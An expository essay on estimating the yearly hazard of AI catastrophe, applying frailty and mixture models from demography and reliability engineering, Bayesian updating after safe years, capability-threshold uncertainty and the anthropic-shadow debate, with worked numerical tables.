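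Mathematicians have derived the rule in several ways. In *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) proved an exact condition under which a mixture of two populations with rising failure rates has a falling failure rate. Dividing their condition by the square of the total survival probability shows that the variance of the failure rates must be at least as large as their average slope.

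### Frailty

With many possible worlds, it is easier to describe their differences with a single number. In 1979 the demographers Vaupel, Manton and Stallard did this for human populations. They gave each person a frailty, an unobserved number that multiplies the standard death rate at every age. Likewise, a world with frailty z has the hazard z × h0(t), where h0(t) is the baseline hazard, the hazard of a world with frailty 1. The baseline cumulative hazard is H0(t).

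Vaupel, Manton and Stallard assumed that initial frailty follows a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance σ². When σ² is small, the distribution is a narrow bell shape around 1. When σ² is 1 or more, most values are below 1 and a few are far above it.

A world with frailty z survives to time t with probability exp(−z H0). The average of this over the gamma distribution is

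S(t) = (1 + σ²H0)^(−1/σ²)

and minus the slope of ln S(t) gives the aggregate hazard:

h̄(t) = h0(t) / (1 + σ²H0(t))

The denominator, which measures selection, starts at 1 and grows as hazard accumulates. Its inverse is the average frailty of the surviving worlds. With a constant baseline hazard of 2 percent a year, H0 reaches 1 in year 50. If σ² = 1, the average frailty has then fallen to a half, so the aggregate hazard is 1 percent a year, and by year 100 it is 0.67 percent. If the worlds differ much less, with σ² = 0.1, the aggregate hazard in year 50 is still 1.8 percent.

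Vaupel and Yashin report in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations* that the frailties of the survivors in this model still follow a gamma distribution, with the same shape and a lower average. The surviving worlds are safer on average, but their frailties always vary as much relative to that average as they did among the original worlds.

The gamma distribution has no special claim to be right. Finkelstein and Esaulova say that it is practically the only one people use, because the calculations are easy. Vaupel and Yashin compared it with a log-normal distribution of the same variance. They calculated how many times higher the baseline hazard is than the aggregate hazard when a given share of the population is left:

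| Variance of frailty | Share left | Gamma | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 5% | 400 | 7.7 |

The choice of distribution hardly matters when differences in frailty are small. When they are large, it matters much more after most of the population is gone, because the gamma distribution then has many more members with a frailty near zero. Anyone who uses the gamma formula for AI risk is therefore assuming a lot about how likely the safest worlds are.

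### Rising hazards that average to a falling one

By the slope formula, the aggregate hazard falls whenever the variance exceeds the average slope, and this can happen even if the hazard rises in every world. Let the baseline cumulative hazard be H0 = 0.01t², with t in years, so that the baseline hazard is 0.02t. The hazard of the average-frailty world, the one with frailty 1, then goes up by 2 percentage points every year. With σ² = 1, the aggregate hazard is

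h̄(t) = 0.02t / (1 + 0.01t²)

| Year | Hazard in the average-frailty world | Share of worlds left | Aggregate hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 80% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 40% | 20% | 8.0% |
| 30 | 60% | 10% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The aggregate hazard peaks at 10 percent in year 10 and falls from then on. At the peak, the two terms of the slope formula cancel. The average frailty of the surviving worlds is 0.5, so their hazards rise by 0.01 a year on average, and the variance of their hazards is also 0.01.

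A hazard of 100 percent a year is a rate, so it does not make catastrophe certain within the year. If a world of average frailty survives to year 50, it has about a 64 percent chance of catastrophe in the following year. But its chance of surviving that long is about one in 72 billion, so it has almost no influence on the aggregate by then. The surviving worlds had an average frailty of 1/26 from the start, and their hazards are rising too.

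How much selection lowers the aggregate hazard depends on how fast the baseline hazard rises. If the baseline is a Weibull hazard with any shape k, the gamma formula gives an aggregate hazard that eventually falls as k/(σ²t), even if the baseline rises as the tenth power of time. If the baseline grows by a constant proportion b a year, the aggregate settles at b/σ², so growth of 10 percent a year with σ² = 1 leads to an aggregate hazard of 10 percent a year. If the baseline's growth rate itself keeps increasing, the aggregate hazard keeps rising.

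Gurland and Sethuraman found that the aggregate hazard can fall from the first day even when the hazard in every world rises exponentially. This happens when the starting hazard times σ² is larger than the growth rate. Suppose the average hazard starts at 20 percent a year and every world's hazard grows by 10 percent a year, with σ² = 1. The aggregate hazard falls to 12 percent by year 10 and 10.7 percent by year 20, by which time the hazard in every world has risen more than sevenfold.

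Finkelstein and Esaulova give possible examples of this effect. Human death rates rise exponentially through adult life but level off among the very old, and death rates in large populations of fruit flies also level off. Differences in frailty between individuals can explain both. The failure rate in a sample of miniature light bulbs rose and then dropped towards zero. But an actual slowing of ageing could produce a similar curve in these cases.

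Even a small credence in a safe world can make the averaged hazard fall. Gurland and Sethuraman mixed a Weibull hazard with k = 3, which rises with the square of time, with a constant low hazard that had a 5 percent share. The combined failure rate turned downward when about 10 percent of the Weibull units were left. With a gentler rise (k = 1.5) and a 30 percent share for the constant hazard, it turned downward when half of the Weibull units were still working. They warn that when engineers pool failure data to get a larger sample, the pooled rate may fall even when every separate rate is rising. A forecaster who averages several AI scenarios does the same kind of pooling.

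### Misleading shapes and comparisons

A mixture of only two groups can produce many different patterns in the overall rate. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects examples from many disciplines. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out, but this need not mean that any of them is reforming. The same decline would also appear if one group reoffended at a constant rate of 6 percent and another at 1 percent. Oil companies need more and more drilling to find the same amount of oil because they found the largest and easiest fields first, and this could happen even if their geologists were steadily improving.

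In another of their examples, two groups of equal size both start with a hazard of 0.01 percent, which grows by a factor of e every 5 years in the frail group and every 10 years in the robust one. The combined hazard climbs to about 6 percent around year 40, drops to 1.3 percent by year 48 as the last frail members die, and is back at 4 percent by year 60. Someone who saw only years 40 to 48 would think conditions were improving quickly. If the groups were possible worlds, the fall would be equally misleading about the future, because the hazard in the surviving world would be rising throughout.

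Selection can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a reckless policy doubles the hazard in the dangerous world, from 10 to 20 percent a year, and makes no difference in the safer world. The aggregate hazard starts at 10.05 percent instead of 5.05. But in year 20 it is 0.47 percent under the reckless policy and 1.3 percent without it, because more of the dangerous worlds have already ended in catastrophe. Demographers call this a mortality crossover. The reported death rates of Black Americans, for example, drop below those of white Americans after about age 75. Vaupel and Yashin say this could come from selection, mistakes in recorded ages or real differences in ageing.

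The opposite mistake is to judge a helpful policy harmful. Vaupel and Yashin show that better medical care for the young can raise death rates among the old, since more frail people live to be old. A pause that removed all hazard in both kinds of world for the first ten years would have a similar effect. When it ended, the aggregate hazard would be 5.05 percent, against 2.8 percent without a pause. The pause would not have made any world more dangerous. The aggregate hazard would be higher because 321 more of the 1,000 worlds would have survived, nearly all of them dangerous ones.

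Hidden changes within a world can have similar effects. Vaupel and Yashin consider a machine with two parallel components that runs as long as either of them works. An AI system could similarly have two independent safeguards that fail unnoticed at constant rates of 10 and 5 percent a year. The hazard of catastrophe starts at zero, because both safeguards would have to fail. It passes 5 percent a year after about 14 years, peaks at 5.5 percent around year 29 and then falls back towards 5 percent. After year 14, the pair has a higher hazard than the better safeguard would have alone, because some of the surviving systems rely on the worse one. Adding the worse safeguard still helps, since it makes survival to any given date more likely. The late fall in the hazard is another effect of selection, because a system that is still safe after many years is probably relying on the better safeguard.

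### The safest worlds govern the long run

In the two-world example, the aggregate hazard approaches 0.1 percent, the hazard of the safer world. More generally, Finkelstein and Esaulova proved that, under mild conditions, the long-run aggregate hazard depends only on the lowest-hazard end of the distribution. If the lowest possible frailty is a positive number a, the aggregate hazard approaches a × h0(t), the hazard of the safest world.

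If frailties extend all the way down to zero, there is no single safest world to approach, and the result depends on how much credence lies near zero. Take a constant baseline of 2 percent a year. One person has gamma frailties with σ² = 1. Another thinks that every frailty between 0 and 2 is equally likely and that higher ones are impossible. Both have an average frailty of 1 at the start:

| Year | Gamma | Equal credence from 0 to 2 |
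|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.67% | 0.93% |
| 500 | 0.18% | 0.20% |

After 500 years their hazards are nearly the same, although the first person believed in extremely dangerous worlds and the second ruled them out. Disagreement about how bad the worst worlds are matters early but becomes less important over time, while disagreement about whether very safe worlds exist becomes more important. If the second person had instead spread the same credence between 0.1 and 1.9, the aggregate hazard would never have dropped below 0.2 percent.

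The dispute with Yampolskiy is therefore about whether to leave any room for doubt that superintelligence is uncontrollable. An average is never lower than its lowest member, so if every world a person thinks possible has a hazard above some shared floor, the aggregate hazard stays above that floor too. Averaging over worlds can't bring the hazard below the floor for someone who is certain that nobody can control superintelligence, but a little doubt can eventually make it fall close to zero. Suppose someone gives 99 percent credence to a world with a hazard of 5 percent a year and 1 percent to a world with none. The aggregate hazard is 4.95 percent at the start and still 4.5 percent in year 50, but it falls to 2 percent in year 100 and 0.02 percent in year 200. These figures are conditional on survival, and the chance of surviving to year 100 is less than 2 percent.

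The averaged hazard can take a very long time to fall, because a hypothesis gains weight only as its rivals accumulate hazard. For example, if we assign 1 percent credence to a world with no hazard and the rest to a world with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the average barely falls in the first thousand years.

### Different laboratories and different worlds

AI laboratories also differ in how careful they are. Catastrophes in the sense used here cannot make the industry safer by removing the reckless laboratories, because one laboratory's catastrophe ends the process for all of them. In Proschan's data, by contrast, the worst aircraft dropped out of the longest intervals.

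Hazards within one world add up. If one laboratory has a hazard of 10 percent a year and another has 0.1 percent, their world has a hazard of 10.1 percent a year for as long as both keep working at the same level of risk. In the example with two possible worlds, which used the same two hazards, the aggregate hazard started at 5.05 percent and fell to 0.17 percent. The chance of reaching year 50 is 0.6 percent with both laboratories in one world and 48 percent with two possible worlds.

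Reliability engineers describe the first case as components in series, where the machine stops if any part fails. Finkelstein and Esaulova's general model adds a hazard that is the same in every world to the one that varies. Selection does not change this shared hazard, because it contributes nothing to the variance across worlds.

Smaller accidents can lower the hazard within a single world. If regulators close reckless laboratories after contained accidents, or customers abandon them, those laboratories drop out and the hazard falls. This effect resembles burn-in and is part of the average within-world slope in the slope formula.

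Differences between laboratories can also matter when people do not know which ones are reckless, because each possibility is then a separate world. In each case below, three laboratories have a combined hazard that averages 3 percent a year. In the first, everyone knows the three hazards. In the second, each laboratory independently has a hazard of either 0 or 2 percent, with equal credence. In the third, all three use the same safety method, and each has a hazard of 0 if it works or 2 percent if it fails.

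| What people are unsure about | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Each laboratory separately | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| A safety method they all share | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.28% |

The variance is zero in the first case, 0.0003 in the second and 0.0009 in the third. Independent uncertainties partly cancel, since a world with three reckless laboratories is much less likely than a world with one or two. A shared unknown raises or lowers all the hazards together, so the aggregate hazard falls fastest in the third case, which is also the one where a single mistaken assumption endangers everyone.

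For the aggregate hazard to keep falling, the unknown factor must also persist. In the models of Vaupel and his colleagues, a person's frailty is fixed for life, and the two worlds above keep their hazards forever. But developers replace their AI models often. Suppose a new model arrives every year and has a hazard of either 10 or 0.1 percent for that year, with equal probability and independently of earlier models. Surviving one model is then no evidence about the hazard of the next. The aggregate hazard falls slightly during each year, from 5.05 to 4.81 percent, and returns to 5.05 when the new model arrives.

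Many facts about AI risk probably lie between these two extremes. The difficulty of controlling a system much more capable than people may be a lasting fact, while a flaw in one training run may disappear with that model. Only the lasting facts produce a lasting decline in the hazard. If each year's model is independent of the others, the hazard averages 4.9 percent a year in every century.

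## Updating the hazard estimate after years without catastrophe

Observers have only one world, so they cannot estimate the hazard by counting how many worlds survive. In the simplest case, the hazard is constant but its size is unknown. As safe years pass, an observer's estimate of it falls along the same curve as the failure rate of a population whose members fail at different constant rates.

### One observer and one unknown hazard

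Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did the calculation for a computer program that has run for some time without failing. The observer begins with a gamma prior, which means that their credence in a hazard of size h, before any evidence, is proportional to

h^(a−1) × e^(−bh)

The observer chooses the positive numbers a and b to express what they believe. The average of the distribution, a/b, is their first estimate of the hazard. If the hazard really is h, the chance of t years without catastrophe is e^(−ht). By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies their prior credence by that chance and gets

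h^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t)h)

This has the same form as the prior, with b + t in place of b. So the estimate after t safe years is

**a/(b + t)**

Adding up this estimate from 0 to t gives a cumulative hazard of a × ln((b + t)/b). Seen from the start, the chance of surviving to t is therefore

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a

Setting a = 1/σ² turns both expressions into the frailty formulas for a population with a constant baseline hazard.

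If the observer sees *x* failures in *t* years, the estimate becomes (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*). The prior works like a record of *a* failures in *b* years. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, a short derivation for predicting how long a web service will last, likewise notes that *b* has the same effect as extra years of observed survival.

Jewell (1978), in *Bayesians Learn While Waiting*, asked whether a person can learn about their remaining lifetime simply by staying alive. Jewell showed that observing an item that is still working provides information, even though its full lifetime is unknown. A survivor does learn about their own hazard, but their forecast is, on average, exactly the one an insurer would calculate from the records of the whole mixed population for people of that age, because those records already allow for the frail members who have died.

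An observer can work out on the first day what their estimate of the AI hazard will be after any number of years without catastrophe. If their prior implies 5 percent now and 4.2 percent after four safe years, then four safe years give them no reason to say that 5 percent was too pessimistic. The prior already included the decline, and the decline does not by itself reduce the total risk that the prior implied.

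Jewell also considered a group of items that share the same unknown hazard. The observer learns faster from a group because the items' running times add up. With a = 1 and b = 20, four years without a failure lower the estimate from 5 to 1.7 percent for ten identical machines, but only to 4.2 percent for one machine, which is the case that applies to a single world.

With a gamma prior, years without a catastrophe lower the hazard estimate but do not reduce the uncertainty relative to the estimate. Similarly, in a population whose hazards follow a gamma distribution, the survivors' hazards stay as varied, relative to their average, as those of the original members. Only failures reduce the observer's relative uncertainty, because they increase the gamma distribution's shape parameter, a.

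### Two priors that start at 5 percent

Two observers can agree on the hazard today but disagree about it in later years. For example, an observer whose prior has a = 1 and b = 20 and one whose prior has a = 0.25 and b = 5 both start with an estimate of 5 percent a year.

| Safe years | (1, 20): estimate | (1, 20): survival | (0.25, 5): estimate | (0.25, 5): survival | Known 5%: survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
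| 0 | 5.0% | 100% | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 83% | 2.8% | 86% | 82% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 50% | 1.0% | 67% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.83% | 17% | 0.24% | 47% | 0.7% |

The estimate halves after b safe years, whatever a is. That takes 20 years for the first observer and five for the second.

The reason is that the two priors spread their credence differently. The (0.25, 5) observer gives 29 percent credence to hazards below 0.1 percent a year and 7 percent to hazards above 20 percent a year, while the (1, 20) observer gives 2 percent to each. In the long run only the credence near zero matters, as it did for frailties, and the estimate is close to a/t whatever the prior's average.

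This also means that waiting cannot settle the disagreement, because a stays where each observer set it as long as no catastrophe occurs. After 20 safe years, one observer estimates the hazard at 2.5 percent a year and the other at 1.0 percent, though both have updated correctly on the same record. That record only slightly favours the (0.25, 5) prior, which gave 20 safe years a probability of 67 percent, compared with 50 percent under the other prior.

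### Neutral priors and the Lindy effect

Ideally, the prior would add no information beyond the data. When there have been a fair number of failures, statisticians can come close to this by making a and b tiny, so that the data dominate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this does not work when there have been no failures. As a and b shrink towards zero, so does the estimate a/(b + t), however long the safe record. The limiting distribution is not a valid probability distribution and is useless for prediction.

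Their substitute is a flat prior, which gives equal credence to equal ranges of hazard, with no upper limit. This corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. The estimate after t safe years is 1/t, and the chance of surviving a further x years is t/(t + x). After four safe years, that means a hazard of 25 percent a year and an even chance of catastrophe in the next four. This estimate is five times the starting figure of the observers above, whereas the other attempt at a neutral prior gives a hazard of zero. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the flat prior rather unrealistic.

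Pierre-Simon Laplace had a similar idea in 1814. He imagined drawing balls from an urn that holds white and black ones in an unknown proportion, with every proportion equally likely at the start. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). People apply the rule to many kinds of unbroken runs, but *Survival Times and Probabilities* notes that the answer depends on the unit of time. Four safe years give a 16.7 percent chance of catastrophe in the next year, while counting them as 48 safe months gives 19.7 percent for the next twelve months. The flat prior in continuous time gives 20 percent regardless of the unit.

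An even chance of lasting as long again is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer remaining lifetimes. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the effect can occur even if things don't become sturdier with age. If the hazard is constant and the observer gives equal credence to every value from zero up to some maximum K, the hazard estimate approaches 1/t as the survival time t grows, whatever K is.

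Ord finds that the Lindy effect has the same limits that apply to mixed populations. It fades if the hazard has a positive floor and disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. He suggests that exponential growth is why human lifetimes don't show the effect.

Ord also separates an empirical Lindy effect, which researchers can check against the recorded lifetimes of many things, such as Broadway plays, from an epistemic one, which exists only in a rational observer's estimates. Only the epistemic kind is available for a catastrophe that happens at most once, and Ord says experiments cannot really refute it. People can still argue about the prior and the model.

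### The estimate moved and the world did not

*Hazard and Survival*, a worked example that answers a question from an online forum, describes a patient whose doctors estimate that a tumour has a 2 percent chance per year of turning malignant. Suppose this figure averages two equally common kinds of patient, with risks of 1 and 3 percent. After one year without malignancy, the odds that the patient is in the low-risk group are 99 to 97, and the estimate for the second year is 1.99 percent. The estimate falls because the patient has learned a little about which kind of tumour it is, not because the tumour has changed.

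The effect is small even over 20 years. The chance of going that long without malignancy is 68 percent for a patient whose risk group is unknown, and 67 percent for one whose risk is known to be 2 percent a year. By the same formula, 20 years without malignancy raise the probability that the patient is in the low-risk group from 50 to only 60 percent.

Ord illustrates this with a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life. The longer an atom lasts, the longer an observer should expect it to keep lasting, because the observer's estimate of the half-life rises even though the atom itself hasn't changed.

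Suppose the true hazard is 5 percent a year, and an observer with the (1, 20) prior has been through 20 safe years. The observer now estimates the hazard at 2.5 percent and the chance of surviving another 20 years at 67 percent. The true chance is still 37 percent, as it was in year 0. The observer has reasoned correctly but cannot tell a lucky run in a dangerous world from an ordinary one in a safer world. If they respond by relaxing the precautions that kept the hazard down to 5 percent, the hazard rises.

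The same mathematics appears in psychologists' studies of impatience. A promised reward may never arrive, so it makes sense to value it less the longer the wait. If the hazard of losing it is constant and known, its value should fall exponentially with the delay. People in experiments instead behave as though the hazard were lower for longer delays, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that a constant hazard can explain this pattern if people are unsure how large the hazard is. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, give the exact formula for an exponential prior over hazards with average k, under which a delay of t multiplies the reward's value by 1/(1 + kt). An exponential prior is a gamma prior with a = 1, so with k = 5 percent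 this is the survival formula of the (1, 20) observer.

Suppose that observer can choose between $100 now and $108 in two years, and loses either payment if the hazard strikes first. The later payment is worth 108/1.1, or $98.20, so they take the $100. If both payments are delayed by 20 years, the $100 is worth $50 today and the $108 is worth $51.40, so they choose to wait for the larger sum. This switch is consistent for a Bayesian. If the hazard has not struck after 20 years, their estimate of it has dropped to 2.5 percent, the $108 is worth $102.90 to them, and they still prefer to wait. A hyperbolic discounter who started afresh in year 20 would instead switch back to the $100.

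People's impatience is weak evidence that they reason about hazards in this way. Story and colleagues show that other motives produce the same curve, such as the chance to invest an early reward at simple interest or the loss from sitting idle while waiting. But they also cite an experiment in which people's stated probability of receiving a delayed reward fell hyperbolically with the delay, as Sozou's explanation requires.

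### How little a safe record proves

The gamma formulas combine the strength of the evidence with the shape of the prior. Comparing just two hypotheses, a constant hazard h and no hazard, isolates the evidence. The probability of surviving t years is e^(−ht) under the first and 1 under the second, so each period of t safe years multiplies the odds on the hazard hypothesis by e^(−ht).

If the dangerous hypothesis puts the hazard h at 5 percent a year and its rival puts it at zero, four years without catastrophe multiply the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.82. An observer who began at even odds ends with 45 percent credence in it. This is the largest possible drop, because a rival with zero hazard predicts survival with certainty. If the rival hazard is 1 percent a year, the credence falls only to 46 percent.

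| Hazard per year | Credence after 4 safe years | Credence after 20 safe years | Safe years needed to reach 5% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 0.005% | 6 |
| 20% | 31% | 1.8% | 15 |
| 5% | 45% | 27% | 59 |
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 294 |
| 0.1% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 2,944 |

Only the product of hazard and time matters, so a record of t years is strong evidence against hazards well above 1/t and says almost nothing about hazards well below it. People who point to several uneventful years can fairly use them against a forecaster who gave catastrophe an even chance each year. They can't use them against one who said 5 percent, because that forecaster also expected the years to be uneventful. (All this takes for granted that people may treat their own survival as ordinary evidence, which is itself in dispute.)

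Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software, where the required hazards are far lower. Rules for civil aircraft require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Under the flat prior, engineers would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more, which would take one copy of the software running continuously for about 114,000 years.

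They then asked how much prior belief could shorten the testing. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the program has run 1,000 hours without failure in testing. One gamma prior that leads to the required conclusion has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. An engineer with that prior gave the program a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test added only 4 points. With a = 0.5, the engineer has to start at 49.9 percent. They say that an engineer must already believe in a million-hour system to believe in it after a test of this length.

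By the same arithmetic, if safe years are the only evidence, the (1, 20) AI observer needs 980 of them to reach a hazard estimate of 0.1 percent a year, and the (0.25, 5) observer needs 245. Anyone who believes today that the hazard is below 0.1 percent is relying mostly on something else, such as an argument about how AI systems work or a view of how badly one has to go wrong before control is lost for good. The belief may be right, but it has to be defended on those grounds.

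Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after about 20 years and thought their basic message still valid. Cheap computers had by then made it possible to simulate very long tests, but engineers still had to trust the equipment that ran the tests and whatever decided if the output was correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit, which some readers had assumed. The confidence a safe record can support depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. AI developers can likewise run a model through a very large number of simulated situations, but the same doubt arises about whether the simulations resemble the conditions in which an AI system could take control.

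### Years that do not count

In every formula so far, t stands for exposure, which calendar time may measure poorly. One reason is growth in use. Suppose each use of AI carries the same small, unknown hazard and the number of uses doubles every year. If the first year's use is one unit, the first four years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the fifth year alone contains 16.

An observer with the (1, 20) prior, now counted in units of use, starts with an estimated hazard of 5 percent per unit. After four safe years covering 15 units, the estimate falls to 1/35, or 2.9 percent. But the fifth year adds 16 units, so the chance of a catastrophe that year is 1 − 35/51, or 31 percent, compared with 5 percent in the first year.

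The other problem is that years before any system could cause a catastrophe do not count as exposure. If the capability threshold were known exactly, we could start counting exposure when a system first reached it. Nobody knows exactly where it lies, and that uncertainty changes the hazard calculation.

Suppose a stronger generation of AI arrives at the start of each year, and the first one that could cause a catastrophe is among the first ten. The observer gives each of the ten a 10 percent chance of being the one. The hazard is zero before that generation arrives and constant afterwards, with the (1, 20) prior for its size.

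By the start of year 5, four years have passed without catastrophe. If the first generation was the dangerous one, all four were years of exposure, and the chance of surviving them was 20/24, or 0.83. If it was the second, there were three years of exposure and the chance was 0.87. The chances are 0.91 for the third generation and 0.95 for the fourth. Survival so far was certain if the dangerous generation is the fifth, which has only just arrived, or one of the five still to come. The observer averages the hazards across the ten cases, weighting each case by its chance of survival so far. The weights add up to 9.56.

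| Start of year | Credence that the threshold has been passed | Estimated hazard now | Estimated hazard beyond the threshold | Estimate if year 1 certainly passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 48% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Four years without catastrophe lower the estimated hazard beyond the threshold, the estimate that matters most for the future, only from 5.0 to 4.8 percent. It would have fallen to 4.2 percent if the threshold were known to have been crossed in year 1. The update is smaller when the timing is unknown because survival can mean either that dangerous systems are less dangerous than feared or that they do not exist yet. The credence that the threshold still lies ahead rises from 50 to 52 percent.

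The hazard rises from 0.5 percent in year 1 to 4.2 percent in year 10 because it becomes increasingly likely that the dangerous generation has arrived. An observer who counts calendar years from the first generation would estimate that it falls over the same decade, getting both its level and its direction wrong. The two estimates converge only after year 10, when every case has passed the threshold.

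Learning whether AI systems have crossed the threshold can change the hazard estimate more than years without a catastrophe. If the observer learned at the start of year 5 that no existing system could cause a catastrophe, their estimate of the current hazard would drop to zero. Their estimate for systems beyond the threshold would go back up to 5 percent, because the four safe years would be no evidence about those systems.

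### Whether safe experience carries over

The threshold model gives no credit for experience with weaker systems, but engineers often do. Littlewood and Strigini describe the usual argument, which treats a new product as one of a population of similar products with a known record. They note that this argument can fail if the sample of past products is too small or if the new product differs from them in some important new respect. For software, they found no accepted measure of similarity. They ask, for example, how similar building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is to building one that carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, if the two are similar at all.

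Even if past and future AI systems are similar enough to compare, a record without catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a development method has produced n products, all successful, and each product has the same unknown probability of success, independent of the others. With a uniform prior on that probability, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product succeeds. Under these assumptions, after ten safe generations of AI, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe is still one in twelve.

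Observing one generation can never take the estimate past the first step of that rule. Jewell's model for cases such as mailed surveys, where some replies never come, also fits items of which an unknown share never fail. If every value of that share is equally likely at the start, the initial estimate is one half, and watching a single item survive forever raises it only to two thirds.

A better argument for carrying experience over relies on stepwise improvement. If each design changes little from the one before, and each stays in service long enough to build a convincing record, Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of ordinary products could lead to a very reliable one, but they doubt that complex systems meet these conditions. Strengthening one part of a mechanical structure can shift the strain to a part that wasn't designed to take it. In some large software programs, reliability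 stops improving after a long history of fixes, because another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

Yampolskiy is the clearest opponent in the AI debate of using the record of weak systems to estimate the risk from strong ones. He argues that today's failures are small only because today's systems are limited. If so, we should expect weak systems to have a harmless record even if strong ones will be fatal. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the record hardly changes the odds. The rate of failures could still carry over from weak systems to strong ones, but the chance that a failure is fatal would not.

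The argument for counting safe years with earlier models would have to be that each model differs only slightly from its predecessor, so most of what people learned about the old one still holds. A rough way to give partial credit is to count each past year as a fraction of a year. If a quarter of the experience carries over, four safe years with earlier models count as one, and the (1, 20) observer's estimate falls from 5 to 4.8 percent. A safe year with the new model then adds one more year of experience.

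## Whether our own survival counts as evidence

Extinction would leave no one to observe it, so anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, however large the hazard was. In an ordinary Bayesian update, that record counts as evidence of safety. Some writers on human extinction think this is a mistake. If they are right, safe years should not lower anyone's estimate of a hazard that would kill everybody.

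Statisticians call this kind of problem an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to collect the data.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, model a single disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption, that may have struck in some past interval. It happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that humans exist today, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the eruption happened at

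PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the chance that people survive it (Q) is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. The other 500 planets are unharmed. So 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was one in two. An estimate based on the inhabited planets would therefore be too low by a factor of 5.5. The general formula for this factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

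Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "anthropic shadow" for events that observers could not find in their own past. For example, nobody could discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth within the last million years, because nobody would be here if one had. They expect this to bias risk estimates for poorly understood hazards that people assess mainly from records on Earth, such as impacts and supervolcanoes. They mostly set man-made hazards aside because deep history offers little data on them.

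Ćirković and colleagues make an exception for particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees argued that accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years and destroyed neither. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the survival of the Earth and Moon is not evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed their destruction.

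The same reasoning would prevent the update in the two-world example, where an observer gives equal credence to a hazard of 10 percent a year and one of 0.1 percent. Normally, 20 safe years lower the credence in the dangerous world to 12 percent and the aggregate hazard to 1.3 percent. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone, every observer in year 20 has seen 20 safe years, whichever world they are in. On the strict shadow view, the record is therefore not evidence for either world, so the credence stays at 50 percent and the aggregate hazard at 5.05 percent. The chance of catastrophe in the following 20 years is then 44 percent, compared with 12 percent on the ordinary view.

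### Evidence that could not have been different

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the premise that a record is uninformative if nobody could have observed a different one. On the standard Bayesian view, people should respond to the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other.

Thomas illustrates this with a fishing net whose holes are six inches wide. The net catches only longer fish, so the catch is no evidence of how many small fish the pond holds. But suppose the person fishing knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond. Then the size of the holes is strong evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net could not have caught one. In the same way, once people know that humanity has lasted this long, the absence of a fatal eruption is no further evidence of how common such eruptions are. But humanity's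 long survival is itself evidence that they are rare.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth and would exist even if a volcano had wiped out all life there. A long record without such an eruption should clearly lower her estimate of the risk. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know the same facts about its history. The relevant difference between them is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect their estimates of the risk.

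The factor of 5.5 is correct, but only for someone who already knows the true chance. If that chance is one half, survivors should expect eruptions in only one interval out of 11. This does not mean that survivors who find one eruption in 11 intervals should put the chance at one half. The table compares the two hypotheses for a planet with that record, where each eruption is fatal nine times in ten.

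| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 intervals | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
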